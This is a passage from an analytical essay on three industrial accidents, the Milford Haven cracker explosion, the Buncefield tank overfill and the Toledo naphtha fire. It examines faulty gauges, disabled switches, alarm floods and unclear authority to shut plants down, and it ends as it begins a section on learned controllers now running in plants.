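The old system would have kept pace with the first filling, removing its 44 cubic metres in twelve minutes. The new one could remove only 7 to 9 cubic metres an hour, about a fifth of that filling at best. Nearly all of the liquid therefore stayed in the drum, and the pause before the second filling became critical. Both fillings fell between the loss of feed at 7.47 and the explosion at 13.23, which leaves at most five hours and twelve minutes between them. Even if the first filling began the moment the feed failed, the new system would have removed only 36 to 47 cubic metres during the pause.

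The second filling was too fast even for the old pump-out system, which would have left about 24 cubic metres in the drum after ten minutes. But the drum had already taken 44 cubic metres that day without the outlet pipe breaking, so an emptied drum would probably have had room for another 24. On these figures, the old system would probably have prevented the release, although the debutaniser would still have been overfull and FV-436 still shut.

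That conclusion assumes that the old pumps would have started promptly and kept running on a morning when power dips were tripping pumps all over the refinery. It also assumes that the slops tanks had room. Neither is certain, but even a pump that ran for only half of the fourteen minutes would have removed 26 cubic metres, more than ten times what the new system could.

The destination of the liquid mattered as well as the rate. The old system removed liquid from the unit by sending it to slops tanks outside. The new one sent it back to the recovery section, where the blocked debutaniser was, so some of the liquid that the debutaniser pushed out to the flare could return to the vessels it had come from. At 7 to 9 cubic metres an hour this added little to the problem, but a faster pump on the same route would not have solved it.

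The final factor was corrosion in the outlet pipe, which the company knew about. The pipe was 750 millimetres across and was not designed to carry liquid and vapour together. A sound pipe might have survived the surge or broken somewhere else, but nobody can work out which from the volumes.

### Who could have stopped the unit

Cutting the feed and heat would have stopped the debutaniser from overflowing into the flare whatever position FV-436 was in, so nobody needed to find the fault first. HSE lists the attempts to keep the cracker running, when it should have been shut down, among the failures behind the accident.

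There were reasons to keep the cracker running. Kerin notes that shutting a unit down is sometimes more dangerous than running it, and restarting a cracker is also hazardous. The refinery also bought some heavy oil from Gulf's refinery across the water, so losing the crude unit did not by itself leave the cracker without feed. Continuing to run may have looked cautious at eight o'clock, when the feed had just returned, but it looks much less cautious by late morning, when the neighbouring units were down, the compressor was failing and there was liquid in the flare drum. Kerin's main criticism is that the staff were handling an emergency while trying to run a unit steadily, which require different kinds of attention.

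The staff had no rule for when to stop trying to recover the plant and shut it down. One lesson in the Joint Research Centre's account is that training should cover when to begin a controlled or an emergency shutdown. Without such guidance, someone has to judge when the situation is bad enough to stop, and each small recovery is a reason to wait. The evacuation policy at the Tank 731 refinery had the same weakness, because it allowed people to act but did not specify when they had to.

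The investigation found that managers in the control room were "helping out" at the controls. This was natural, since the two operators were overwhelmed by alarms, and it probably relieved them a little. But it also occupied the people best placed to step back, compare one vessel with the next, and ask whether the unit should be running at all. A manager who is acknowledging alarms has the same narrow view as the operator in the next chair. And when a senior person works the controls, an operator may reasonably assume that someone has already decided to keep the unit running.

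There were managers at Milford Haven, but nobody was doing a manager's job. This doesn't fit well with Lawler's argument, based on a comparison of several disasters, that the people who could have handled false information were absent when it mattered. Lawler cites Milford Haven because the accident happened on a Sunday. The timing of the disasters as a group is also weak evidence. A 40-hour office week leaves out 128 hours, so about three quarters of accidents in a plant that never stops should happen at night or at the weekend by chance alone. Lawler makes a stronger point about design, which is that engineers size a flare for the largest single emergency they foresee, not for two unlikely ones together, and tend to plan staffing the same way.

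### Three computer systems

One of the cracker's three computer systems was the distributed control system, which ran the loop containing FV-436. Another, the critical process controller, could raise alarms and shut equipment down by itself. According to the Joint Research Centre, it protected three areas: the main reaction system, the gas compressor and the power recovery train, which draws energy from the unit's hot exhaust gas. It did not protect the debutaniser or the flare drum. Apart from the relief valves and the small pump, the last defence against overfilling those two vessels was an operator noticing an alarm.

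HSE addressed this gap by recommending that "ultimate plant safety should not rely on operator response to a control system alarm", as quoted by Human Factors 101. An independent high-level switch on the debutaniser, wired to cut off its feed, would not have depended on the 79 per cent gauge or on anyone's attention. This is the clearest case for more automation at Milford Haven, and the automation is of the simplest kind. The switch would have had to be designed with the rest of the unit in mind, because cutting the feed to one column sends liquid or gas back to another. The compressor was a protected machine, and when it stopped, its gas added to the load on the flare.

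The third system was an optimizer, which the operators used only when the unit was running stably. The investigation report does not attribute any part of the accident to it.

The optimizer at the Humber refinery, from the same years, shows why systems of that generation were suited to stable running. As Rowlands and colleagues describe it, the system used equations for a cracker in a steady state. Every six hours it updated this model with data averaged over the previous two hours, then calculated the feed rate and temperatures that would earn the most within the unit's limits. A faster controller, running once a minute, moved the plant towards the main targets. At Milford Haven, less than six hours passed between the first loss of feed and the explosion, and two-hour averages from that morning would have described a state the plant was never in.

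The Humber engineers also installed new level controllers, which let levels drift a little in normal running but reacted strongly when a vessel was nearly full or empty. As a result, operators saw fewer overfull vessels. Such a controller would not have freed FV-436, because it could send at most a signal of 100 per cent, which the valve was already receiving.

A Swedish refinery was more careful about missing measurements. *FCCU Advanced Control System Achieves 2-Month Payout* (Eriksson, Tomlins and Dash, 1992) reports a project there that raised a cracker's throughput by about 10 per cent. One instrument on the debutaniser could not be installed without a plant shutdown, so the refinery delayed the advanced controls for that column until it could be.

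### The control structure, link by link

In the cracker's control structure, the vessels and pipes are at the bottom, with the control loops and the protective system just above them. The operators come next, then the managers, who also answer for maintenance and for changes to the plant. The links had failed in different ways:

| Link | Condition on 24 July 1994 |
|---|---|
| Level controller down to FV-436 | Broken: command sent, valve stayed shut |
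| FV-436 up to the operators | Broken: the signal stood in for the position |
| Debutaniser level up to controller and operators | Broken: 79 per cent while the vessel overfilled |
| Flow meter up to the operators | Broken: flow shown past a shut valve |
| Splitter level up to the operators | Working, but nobody drew the conclusion |
| Alarms up to the operators | Overloaded |
| Protective system down to debutaniser and flare drum | Never built |
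| Flare drum's automatic pump-out | Working, at a small fraction of its former rate |
| Operators down to the unit's feed | Available, but not used to shut the unit down |
| Managers down to the operators | Broken: managers at the controls, no clear point for stopping |
| Maintenance down to the instruments | Broken: 24 of 39 tested loops needed attention |
| Safety review down to plant changes | Missing for the 1991 pump-out change |

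Four of the twelve are faults that better instruments on and around one vessel would have fixed. A position sensor on FV-436 would have been the cheapest of these, and its reading would have directly contradicted the others. The operators might not have believed it, because it would have been one more instrument in a plant where many were faulty. A mismatch between signal and position would also have needed its own alarm, which would have appeared on the screen among the other high-priority alarms.

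The parts of the causal chain that worked as intended are in a way more troubling than those that failed, because no inspection would have found a fault in them. The splitter's gauge was right for over four hours. The pump-out operated as it had been set up to in the 1991 change. The operators could have shut the unit down at any time in the morning, and this was the only remedy that did not require knowing which reading was false.

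## Buncefield, 2005: a stuck gauge, a dead switch and a pipeline run by others

An overfull storage tank is a simpler problem than an overfull column in a cracker, because petrol comes in through a pipe, nothing reacts, and only the level matters. But at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England, nobody in the control room was watching the level in the tank that overflowed, and the people who set the flow into it had no reading of the level.

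Two accounts cover the night in detail. *Buncefield* is a report by the Competent Authority, in which HSE and the Environment Agency jointly regulate such sites. *Colour Quest Ltd & Ors v Total Downstream UK Plc & Ors* (Steel, 2009) is the High Court judgment on the claims for damages.

### The night of 10 December

Shortly before 19:00 on Saturday 10 December 2005, the day supervisor started a delivery of 8,400 cubic metres of unleaded petrol into Tank 912, which could hold 6,000. The tank had room for only 4,971 cubic metres below its first fixed alarm, so the two night supervisors who took over at 19:00 would have to switch the flow to another tank before morning. At about 03:05 the level display stuck at 12.188 metres, or 96 per cent full, while petrol kept coming in at about 550 cubic metres an hour.

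| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 03:05 | The display sticks at 12.188 m |
| 03:29 | The true level passes the "high" alarm, set at 12.630 m |
| 03:34 | It passes the "high-high" alarm, set at 12.730 m |
| About 03:55 | It passes the independent switch, set at 13.114 m |
| 05:20 or 05:37 | The tank begins to overflow |
| 05:50 | A tanker driver reports a smell of petrol and a white mist |
| 05:53 | Controllers elsewhere raise the flow to about 900 m³ an hour |
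| 05:59 | A supervisor diverts the wrong pipeline |
| 06:01 | The vapour explodes |

The time for the switch is calculated from how fast the tank was filling. The level rose 10 centimetres in the five minutes between the two alarm heights, and at that rate it would have reached the switch about 19 minutes later. A working switch would therefore have closed the valves nearly an hour and a half before the tank overflowed, even on the earlier estimate.

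While the display stood still, about 1,660 cubic metres of petrol entered the tank, more than a quarter of its capacity. About 1,540 of that entered between 03:05 and 05:53, and the other 120 in the last eight minutes, at the higher rate. How much spilled depends on when the overflow began. The Competent Authority puts the start at 05:37, which gives about 270 cubic metres and fits its figure of over 250,000 litres. Steel puts it at 05:20, which gives about 420 cubic metres, or a little over 300 tonnes, and fits the 300 tonnes in the judgment. According to ARIA, the French government's accident database, the display stuck at two-thirds full. That cannot be right, because the remaining third would have taken more than three and a half hours to fill.

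The petrol fell down the side of the tank, broke into droplets and evaporated into cold, still air, forming a mist about 360 metres across. The mist exploded, injuring 43 people and starting a fire that burned for five days and engulfed more than 20 tanks. Nobody died, largely because the industrial estate next door was quiet early on a Sunday.

### Three alarms on one gauge

The gauge supplied the display and three alarms: the "high", the "high-high" and a "user" alarm that supervisors could set themselves. The reading had stuck below all three alarm levels, so none could sound.

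The supervisors had come to depend on these alarms to tell them when a tank was nearly full. Steel found from the gauging system's records that the level reached the high alarm in more than a fifth of fillings, while supervisors hardly ever set the user alarm. The supervisor in charge of the filling did not look at the display for Tank 912 until the overflow was reported. The stuck gauge therefore did its harm by keeping the alarms silent, not by directly misleading anyone. At Milford Haven, by contrast, the operators had three false readings in front of them.

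The screen layout made this easy. One monitor served the whole gauging system and could fully display only one tank at a time. Supervisors stacked the windows, and that night the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back, behind four others.

An American Petroleum Institute standard, which the parties in the court case accepted as best practice, already warned against this practice of using high-level alarms to control routine filling. It called for operators to plan each filling, compare the indicated level with the expected one at regular intervals, and stop receiving fuel if a gauge stuck. The depot had no written instructions of this kind.

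The gauge on Tank 912 had stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service on 31 August, or about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising the gauge to its highest position and letting it settle again. At other times they called Motherwell Control Systems, the maintenance contractor, which never established the cause. The depot had an electronic defect log, but the 14 failures were not in it, probably because a fault that supervisors could clear by resetting the gauge seemed too minor to record. The operations manager did not know how often the gauge failed.

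A simple calculation from the pumping schedule could have replaced the gauge that night. At the scheduled rate of about 500 cubic metres an hour, the tank's 4,971 cubic metres of room would last just under ten hours, until about 04:45. The real flow was faster, so the tank passed the high alarm level more than an hour before then, but a timer set for 04:45 would still have rung at least 35 minutes before the overflow.

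The supervisors kept a small alarm clock in the control room. Fiona Macleod, in the Loss Prevention Bulletin's twentieth-anniversary special issue, *Buncefield* (2025), calls it "a cry for help" from staff who no longer trusted their gauges. The Competent Authority says only that supervisors used it to time the boundaries between batches on one pipeline, and occasionally to remind themselves that a tank was nearly full. Either way, the clock gave them a safeguard that did not depend on the gauge, though it worked best on a pipeline whose flow they knew.

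More automation could also have helped. Later versions of the gauging software could raise an alarm when the level readings conflicted with the filling data, and such an alarm might have sounded soon after 03:05, some two hours before the overflow. But the software would have needed data showing that Tank 912 was filling. The control room received no flow data for that pipeline, and supervisors almost never used the gauging system's indicators for the direction of fuel movement. Without either, an upgraded system might have treated the flat reading as normal for a tank at rest.

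### The switch and its padlock

The high-level switch worked independently of the gauge. A lid floated on the petrol inside the tank. If the lid rose high enough, it would lift a hanging weight, which would raise a magnet and trip the switch. The switch would then sound an alarm and close valves on the incoming pipelines.

Technicians tested the switch with a lever. The switch worked normally when the lever was horizontal, and raising the lever set off the alarm circuit just as a rising lid would. The manufacturer, TAV Engineering, had designed the same switch to detect low levels too, and technicians tested it in that use by lowering the lever. On a high-level switch, lowering the lever disabled the switch. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal. Without the padlock, a technician could leave the lever down, or it could fall by itself.

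A technician could therefore raise the lever, hear the alarm, record a successful test and leave the switch disabled. Motherwell serviced the switch on Tank 912 in November 2005 and left it without a padlock.

TAV knew what the padlock was for and that customers used its switches at high-hazard sites, but it did not pass on clear instructions. Motherwell's staff apparently thought the padlock was there to stop tampering. They had not obtained the technical data that would have corrected them, so they could not pass it on to their customer. None of the depot's staff knew that the padlock had to go back on after a test. The Competent Authority blames all three companies and believes the depot could have found this out. An account in the Loss Prevention Bulletin by Wayne Vernon, a former HSE inspector, supports that view. He recalls finding no padlock on the switch of a surviving tank run by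 the same company, although another company's switches on the other side of a chain-link fence all had theirs.

The lever's lowered position served no purpose on Tank 912. After the accident, TAV added a pin that stopped the lever from going below horizontal, so nobody had to remember to fit the padlock.

The gauge and the switch had separate sensors, but the same contractor maintained both, and the site did not track faults in either. The gauge often stuck and the switch was often out of order, and the site tolerated the faults in each by relying more on the other. In 2004 the depot used Tank 912 for about three months while knowing that its earlier switch did not work. The only written instructions that mentioned overfilling described the switch as preventing it.

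A clear warning came in August 2003, when the gauge on Tank 903 stuck during a delivery with the same two supervisors on duty. The level rose about four metres and passed the high-high alarm before the switch closed the inlet valve. An incident report blamed an inadequate procedure and suggested better communication with the pipeline's controllers. According to Steel, head office did not respond. The incident may have looked less serious than it was because the switch had prevented a spill.

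### Who could stop the flow

Three pipelines supplied the depot. The supervisors ran one of them, the Finaline, from their own control room. For historical reasons, controllers at Kingsbury ran the other two, which belonged to United Kingdom Oil Pipelines (UKOP). Tank 912 was filling from the southern UKOP line.

| | Finaline | UKOP lines |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the flow and timing | Depot supervisors | Controllers at Kingsbury |
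| Who chose the tank | Depot supervisors | Depot supervisors |
| Flow rate visible at the depot | Yes | No |
| Emergency stop in the control room | Yes | No |
| Place on the shift handover form | Yes | No; supervisors added notes if they thought of it |

The supervisors could move a UKOP delivery from one tank to another, but they could not shut the line down themselves. In an emergency they had to telephone another terminal or get someone to a manual call point on the neighbouring site. The high-level switch was the only other way to stop the line, so the missing padlock removed one of the three ways to stop it as well as the tank's last protection. The screen had a red "stop" button meant to close the valves at the tanks, but the installers had never connected it, and several supervisors did not know this.

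The controllers at Kingsbury, by contrast, had authority over the flow but no feedback from the tank. Andy Brazier, a risk consultant writing in the Loss Prevention Bulletin, identifies this lack of feedback as one of the main lessons of the accident. Its effect is clearest at 05:53, when the tank had been overflowing for at least 16 minutes and the controllers raised the flow by more than 60 per cent without telling the depot. According to ARIA, the rate into Tank 912 rose because a parallel delivery to another tank had stopped. The controllers could see only the pipeline, so they presumably regarded this as a routine adjustment.

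The supervisors could switch tanks, but even that helped only if they knew which pipeline was filling which tank. At 05:59 the supervisor who had gone outside radioed that a tank seemed to have split. His colleague in the control room correctly took this to be Tank 912, but wrongly thought the Finaline was filling it. So he diverted the Finaline from Tank 915 to Tank 911, and petrol kept flowing into Tank 912.

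The mix-up seems to date from the previous morning. At the end of his earlier night shift, this supervisor told the day supervisor that the Finaline was feeding Tank 912, when it was feeding Tank 915. The day supervisor discovered the mistake and put the UKOP delivery into Tank 912 ten minutes before the evening handover, but did not mention the change. At the Finaline's net rate that night of 140 to 240 cubic metres an hour, Tank 912 would have taken more than 20 hours to fill, so a supervisor who believed the Finaline was filling it had no reason to expect a problem before morning. However, records from the start of the shift show the right pipeline, and neither supervisor gave evidence in court. Steel concluded that there was "a wholly muddled understanding".

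By then the wrong diversion made little difference. The right one would have kept at most 30 cubic metres of fuel out of the tank in the two minutes before the explosion, and the vapour cloud had already spread beyond the site. The wrong diversion matters mainly as evidence of what the supervisor believed.

The working conditions made such confusion more likely. The depot's throughput had quadrupled since the late 1960s, with a large jump in 2002 when a neighbouring terminal closed. Supervisors worked 12-hour shifts, sometimes seven in a week, and tried to allow 15 unpaid minutes for a handover. They understood that UKOP deliveries had priority, because slowing or stopping them might bring a financial penalty.

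### The control structure

Elliott (2016), in *CAST Analysis of the Buncefield Incident*, a presentation for the consultancy DNV GL, draws the supervisors, the switch, the managers and the contractors as controllers. The table adds the Kingsbury controllers and fills in what the regulators and the court found:

| Controller | What it controlled | Feedback it had | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
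| Supervisors | Choice of tank | Gauge, alarms, handover | Gauge stuck, alarms silent, handover incomplete |
| High-level switch | Inlet valves | Floating lid | Disabled by its own test lever |
| Kingsbury controllers | Flow and timing | Pipeline readings, no tank level | Raised the flow during the overflow |
| Motherwell | Installation and testing of the switch | Test results, supplier's information | Left the padlock off |
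| Operations manager | Defect log, handover system, display specification | Defect log | The log did not contain the 14 gauge failures |
| Total's head office | Safety manual, engineering support | Near-miss reports | No response to the 2003 report |
| Joint venture's board | Money, legal duties as operator | Terminal manager's reports | Met for two hours every six months |

Elliott's diagrams leave Kingsbury out. They show the supervisor sending a "close command" to the valve, as if the depot could shut off the supply itself. This is a serious omission in a method meant to find gaps in control, because it obscures the division of authority over the UKOP lines. An analyst who starts from the depot's own equipment can easily miss a controller who works for someone else. The equipment was also hard to trace on site. Vernon remembers control loops in which one company owned the sensor, another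 the logic and a third the cable between them, and suspects that no one had fully traced them for a decade.

Elliott describes managers whose duties overlapped. The oil companies Total and Chevron owned this part of the depot through a joint venture, Hertfordshire Oil Storage Ltd. The venture was the legal operator but had no employees. Everyone on the site worked for Total, which also wrote the safety manual. According to the Judicial Communications Office's *Summary of Commercial Court judgment* (2009), the venture's board was "incapable of being concerned with day to day operations".

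After the explosion, Total argued that the joint venture was liable for the supervisor's negligence, and Chevron argued that Total was. The main issue at the trial, which ran from October to December 2008, was who had the authority to tell a supervisor how to fill a tank. Steel decided that Total did. A criminal court later convicted the joint venture, as operator, of failing to take all the measures necessary to prevent a major accident, and Total pleaded guilty to three other charges. Before the accident, neither company had made sure that someone wrote a procedure for filling tanks, even though the site's own safety report had discussed a fire caused by overfilling Tank 912.

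### Overfill protection since Buncefield

The Major Incident Investigation Board, which ran the official inquiry, published *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* (2007). It called for a systematic assessment of how reliable each site's protection needed to be and for high-integrity systems to keep fuel in the tank. Regulators and industry then worked out the details in a joint 2009 report, which HSE's *Buncefield 20 years on* credits with new benchmarks for overfill prevention and automatic shutdown. The central remedy is a sensor, separate from the gauge, that stops the filling without waiting for an operator.

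On 23 October 2009 petrol overflowed from tank 409 at the Caribbean Petroleum terminal near San Juan, Puerto Rico, and the vapour cloud exploded. The blast injured three people and damaged about 300 homes, according to Safety and Health Magazine's *CSB issues final report on Caribbean Petroleum explosion, makes recommendations*. The card that should have sent the tank's level to the control room was out of service, so operators read a mechanical gauge on the tank and recorded the level hourly. The terminal had no other protection against overfilling. Inspectioneering (2015) quotes an investigator from the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), who concluded that additional protection, such as an independent alarm or automatic overfill protection, would most likely have prevented the release. That is convincing, since either could have worked whatever the gauge showed. But Buncefield already had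 an independent automatic switch, which failed because nobody understood its test lever. Adding such a device would probably have been enough in Puerto Rico, but Buncefield also needed a way to detect that its switch wasn't working.

Germany's rules come closer to dealing with both problems. In 2009, the country's Commission for Plant Safety recommended that overfill protection either have a back-up or monitor itself, as Mark Hailwood, a German specialist, explains in the Loss Prevention Bulletin. Sites should quickly detect failures of the level gauge, the overfill protection and the valves, and stop filling when they find one. Under that rule, there would have been reason to stop the delivery each of the 14 times the gauge stuck during a filling. The control room should also receive a signal confirming that the remotely operated valves have worked, which was missing at Milford Haven. When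 the inlet valve closes, the pump must also stop, which gives the tank's protection some control over the supply. Hailwood considers a mechanical switch like Buncefield's effectively unacceptable under these criteria.

Brazier writes in an anniversary assessment that the depot's operators knew its operating limits well and that the overfill did not result from any deliberate departure from safe practice. This is probably fair to the supervisors on the night, who did not know that the tank was nearly full, but it is too generous about the depot's routine. The Competent Authority found that supervisors sometimes let levels rise past the high-high alarm when space was short, and that there was "no tank filling system worth its name". Hailwood ends another anniversary assessment by asking whether other European countries changed their practices or set standards for overfill protection, but does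 not have an answer.

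## Toledo, 2022: too many alarms in a modern control room

On 20 September 2022 a cloud of naphtha, a liquid similar to petrol, caught fire at a refinery near Toledo, Ohio, that BP ran for a joint venture with Husky. The fire killed two brothers who worked there, Ben and Max Morrissey. The control room had a distributed control system, colour-coded alarm priorities and a database of past readings, which are the kind of equipment a learned optimizer needs. Engineers had also written alarm standards in the years since Milford Haven. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) reconstructs how the operators were overwhelmed anyway.

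### The first upset

The refinery's main distillation tower, Crude 1, separated crude oil by boiling point. Naphtha left the top as vapour, condensed, and collected in an overhead drum with some water. The naphtha could then go to a hydrotreater for further processing, to a gas plant that used it to wash sulphur compounds out of fuel gas, or to storage.

At about 19:10 on the evening before the fire, a board operator partly closed the valve that controlled the drum's water level, to send more water to another unit. The water rose until it spilled into the naphtha outlet. The drum's water gauge then stayed at 69 per cent because the water could rise no higher. Staff had replaced the old gauge, which read 100 per cent when the water overflowed, during a maintenance shutdown earlier that year. Nobody told the operators that the new gauge would read 69 per cent at the same level.

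The water passed through the gas plant and raised the flow and pressure in the heat exchangers ahead of the hydrotreater. A relief valve opened at about 03:20. Soon after 07:00, another began opening and closing so violently that it shook the pipes. An outside operator radioed, "I really need somebody to ok me to block that PSV in," meaning the relief valve. At 07:48 the outside operators asked to bypass the exchanger, but the refinery coordinator, who was in the control room and could not see the pipes shaking, did not agree until 07:55. By then a leak had started so close to the bypass valve that nobody could reach the valve. A small drain pipe broke off at 08:12, about 29 tonnes of naphtha escaped without igniting, and the staff shut the hydrotreater down.

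### One outlet for the naphtha

The gas plant normally passed its naphtha on to the hydrotreater, so the operators had to bypass the gas plant too. They closed its naphtha inlet and fully opened a line that carried gas around the plant to the fuel gas mix drum, which blended gas for the refinery's furnaces and boilers. But they left open the gas inlet to the plant's absorber tower. If liquid in the tower rose to that inlet, it could run through the gas line into the mix drum.

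Crude 1 kept running, but its naphtha could go only to storage. This was enough in steady operation but not during an upset. Between 10:20 and 16:17 the tower's pressure exceeded the setting of its lowest relief valve 11 times. That afternoon managers and engineers met and considered shutting Crude 1 down or putting it on circulation, which keeps the tower warm but takes in no crude, but they decided against both. One of them summarised the meeting in an email but never sent it, and the CSB found no evidence that the night shift learned what had been decided.

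At 16:56 a night-shift board operator began cutting off all the light crude, about a third of the feed, to reduce naphtha. A pump automatically replaced it with heavy crude. The abrupt change reached the tower about 40 minutes later, upset its temperatures and sent a surge of vapour to the top. The overhead drum filled from 47 to 89 per cent in five minutes. The operators feared that liquid would reach a compressor and shut down another unit.

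They decided to send the excess naphtha to the bypassed gas plant. A feed drum beyond the plant's absorber tower was only 36 per cent full, and they thought it could store the naphtha. They did not know that the day shift had closed the valve at the bottom of the tower at 13:30, which blocked the path to the drum.

### The last hour

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 17:41 | A board operator opens the naphtha valve to the gas plant |
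| 17:53 | Two high-level alarms sound for the absorber tower |
| 18:06 | A board operator shelves both alarms, temporarily removing them from the screen |
| 18:09 | Naphtha begins to enter the mix drum through the gas line |
| 18:10 | The mix drum's high-level alarms sound |
| 18:16 | A board operator asks the outside operators to check the drum |
| 18:20 | The Crude 1 furnace smokes, because naphtha has reached it |
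| 18:21 | A board operator tells them to "drain it as fast as you guys can" |
| 18:27 | The refinery coordinator orders a shutdown of the refinery |
| 18:32 | The brothers open small valves that release naphtha to the ground |
| 18:38 | They open a larger maintenance valve |
| 18:46 | The vapour ignites |
| 19:04 | A board operator realises where the naphtha is coming from and closes the valve |

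Draining the drum was unlikely to work. Naphtha was flowing towards it at more than 124 cubic metres an hour, the most the meter could show. BP estimated that, fully open, the drain to the flare could remove 65 cubic metres an hour and the drain to the sewer 103. An outside operator at first opened the sewer drain only two or three turns. The naphtha valve was 79 per cent open, and fully open it could pass about 199 cubic metres an hour, more than both drains together could remove. The sure remedy was to close that valve, which only the control room was in a position to do. The board operators instead sent people to deal with the overflow by hand.

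The outside operators seem to have thought they were draining a solution of water and amine, a chemical that removes hydrogen sulphide from gas, though nobody can be sure. That solution usually collected in the drum and does not burn, and the operators had not heard about the naphtha transfer. The brothers wore breathing apparatus, which would have protected them from hydrogen sulphide but not from fire. The refinery had no procedure for a high level in the mix drum, though its general rules forbade draining anything to the ground.

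Comparing two gauges on the drum could have shown that the liquid was too light to be amine solution. One used radar, which works at any liquid density, and it read full. The other calculated the level from the liquid's weight, using a relative density of 0.998, which is right for amine solution. The naphtha's relative density was about 0.67, so at full level this gauge would read 0.67 ÷ 0.998, or 67 per cent, which is where it stopped. The refinery's new owner has since added an alarm that sounds when the two readings differ by more than 10 percentage points.

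The radar readings had also been missing from the refinery's database since August 2021, although operators in the control room could still see them. If a learned optimizer had been trained on the last year of stored data, its only readings of the drum's level would have come from the gauge that was inaccurate for naphtha.

At 18:32 the brothers opened a valve on that gauge's connection, and its reading dropped to zero. Three minutes later a board operator radioed that the level "might have broke", although the drum was still full. Meanwhile, a detector beside the drum had detected flammable gas and sounded a horn outdoors. A configuration error had disabled its alarm in the control room, so operators could have noticed the gas only by checking the detector's reading.

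### 3,712 alarms in twelve hours

Between 06:50 and 18:49 the console for Crude 1 and the neighbouring units received 3,712 alarms, or one every 12 seconds. One person usually ran the console, but two people worked the night shift that night, one of whom had less than a month's experience of working alone in the control room. They received 281 alarms in their worst ten minutes, a slightly higher rate than in the last minutes at Milford Haven. One of them recalled, "Almost everything's in manual and alarms are still just pouring in."

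The British guidance, EEMUA 191, rates 20 to 100 alarms in the ten minutes after a major upset as "hard to cope with", and more than 100 as "definitely excessive" and very likely to make operators abandon the alarm system. ISA-18.2, the International Society of Automation's standard, defines a flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes. It recommends that a console spend less than about 1 per cent of its time in flood, measured over at least 30 days. The ASM Consortium, a group of companies and universities that BP had belonged to since 1994, advises a review whenever the peak exceeds 50 alarms in ten minutes.

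| Guidance | Recommended limit | Toledo, 20 September 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| EEMUA 191 | Fewer than 10 alarms in ten minutes after an upset | 24 to 281 on the night shift before the fire |
| ASM Consortium | Review if the peak exceeds 50 in ten minutes | Above 50 for four hours |
| ISA-18.2 | In flood less than about 1% of the time, over 30 days | In flood 69% of the day |

The CSB objects that a monthly average can hide a dangerous day. One per cent of a month is 7.2 hours, so a console could be in flood for most of a shift and still meet the target. The flood at Toledo took up 69 per cent of a day, or 16.5 hours, which alone is 2.3 per cent of a 30-day month. That would have exceeded the target, but a monthly figure would have shown it only after the fire.

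Earlier in 2022, the console was in alarm flood for 0.18 per cent of the time in January, 0.30 per cent in February and 1.32 per cent in March. The figure was 13.13 per cent, or about 98 hours, in July, when the refinery restarted after maintenance, and 3.94 per cent in August, which included another restart. Floods were rare in steady running and frequent during restarts, when operators have the most to do. These figures cover one console over a few months, so they don't establish how common floods are across the industry.

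Many of the alarms were repeats. From 17:30 to 18:45 the console received 765 alarms from 203 sources, and six sources produced nearly half of them. Filters can reduce repeats by ignoring brief or small crossings of an alarm limit. The CSB concludes that using these filters more fully would have made the flood more manageable and that the operators could then have stopped the naphtha. That may be too hopeful, because even if each source had sounded only once in those 75 minutes, the two operators would have received 27 alarms every ten minutes, or 13 to 14 each.

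To get below ten, engineers would also have to decide in advance which groups of alarms operators can do without during an upset, and suppress them. This is risky because an engineer could easily have taken the most frequent alarm that evening for a nuisance. It warned of high flow from the gas plant to the mix drum, the path the naphtha was taking. At 18:30 it sounded 22 times in one minute, and nobody in the control room appears to have acted on it.

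A board operator noticed the absorber tower's high-level alarms and shelved them, so overload does not explain everything. The operators had sent naphtha to that plant on purpose, and a high level there may not have surprised them. Fewer alarms would have given them more time to think, but they would still have needed to know that the bottom valve was shut and the gas line was open.

Modern controls and published alarm standards did not prevent alarm overload at Toledo. But the refinery had no display comparing what entered the absorber tower with what left it, and the US workplace safety regulator cited BP over slow-loading screens on one of the control boards. The accident was therefore only a partial test of better screens. One accident also cannot show how often good alarm systems keep an upset under control, because there is usually no accident to investigate when they do.

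### Who could have shut the unit down

Refinery policy gave all workers the right and the responsibility to stop anything that might be unsafe, and some operating procedures let qualified operators shut a unit down. Some staff told investigators they felt able to use this power, and some had done so before. But that evening nobody ordered a shutdown until naphtha had reached the furnaces. One board operator thought it was a "normal upset" and that "we can get this".

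The policy did not specify how bad conditions had to be, and neither did the evacuation policy at the Tank 731 refinery. A separate policy on abnormal situations did not apply, because it covered equipment bypassed without a procedure, and the gas plant had a bypass procedure.

The CSB lists the failure to shut down or go to circulation among the contributing causes. It considers that using stop-work authority was absolutely necessary that evening, but calls this authority a last resort because one person under stress has to dissent from a group. It also recommends a policy that clearly gives employees the power to stop unsafe work. The refinery already had a similar policy, so the recommendation mainly adds detailed procedures and regular training.

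Another, more useful recommendation calls for guidance on when an upset has become too difficult to manage and what to do then. The new owner has written a procedure for Crude 1 that sets such limits, including one for excessive tower pressure. According to the CSB, it would have required a shutdown or circulation before noon on the day of the fire. The operators could have followed it without knowing where the naphtha was going.

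### An overflow that had happened before

In November 2019 a board operator had opened the same naphtha valve, also to relieve a high level in the overhead drum. Naphtha overflowed along the same route into the mix drum, and the two gauges there disagreed in the same way. That time the operators closed the valve before naphtha reached the furnaces. The refinery's investigators used Five Whys, which traces a chain of causes by repeatedly asking why. They concluded that a tower had become too cold and plugged, and they recommended measures only against that. A 2020 hazard review of the gas plant did not consider the incident, because the mix drum fell under the Crude 1 review.

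In 2016, before the gas plant was running, BP's design team had also removed a simple automatic control that would have closed the naphtha valve when the absorber tower's level was high. The team thought a relief valve was enough. On the day of the fire, the control would probably have acted at about 17:53, about 16 minutes before naphtha reached the mix drum. As at Milford Haven, a little more automation would probably have prevented the accident.

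BP also ran the Texas City refinery, where operators overfilled a tower during a start-up in 2005 and the resulting explosion killed 15 people. That tower's level gauge was likewise calibrated for a liquid of the wrong density, and nothing automatically stopped the filling. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, published in March 2025, repeats a lesson from the Toledo investigation, that companies need systems for spreading what they learn from accidents, including those at other companies. After Texas City, for example, ExxonMobil checked about 500 of its own pressure vessels for the risk of overfilling and found that 30 per cent needed further measures to reduce it.

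## Learned controllers now running in plants

Learned software controls or advises on parts of a few chemical plants, mostly during steady production rather than upsets like the one at Toledo. The best-known example has controlled two valves on a distillation column in Japan since 2022. Almost everything published about its performance comes from the company that sells it and the company that uses it.

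### Two valves at Yokkaichi

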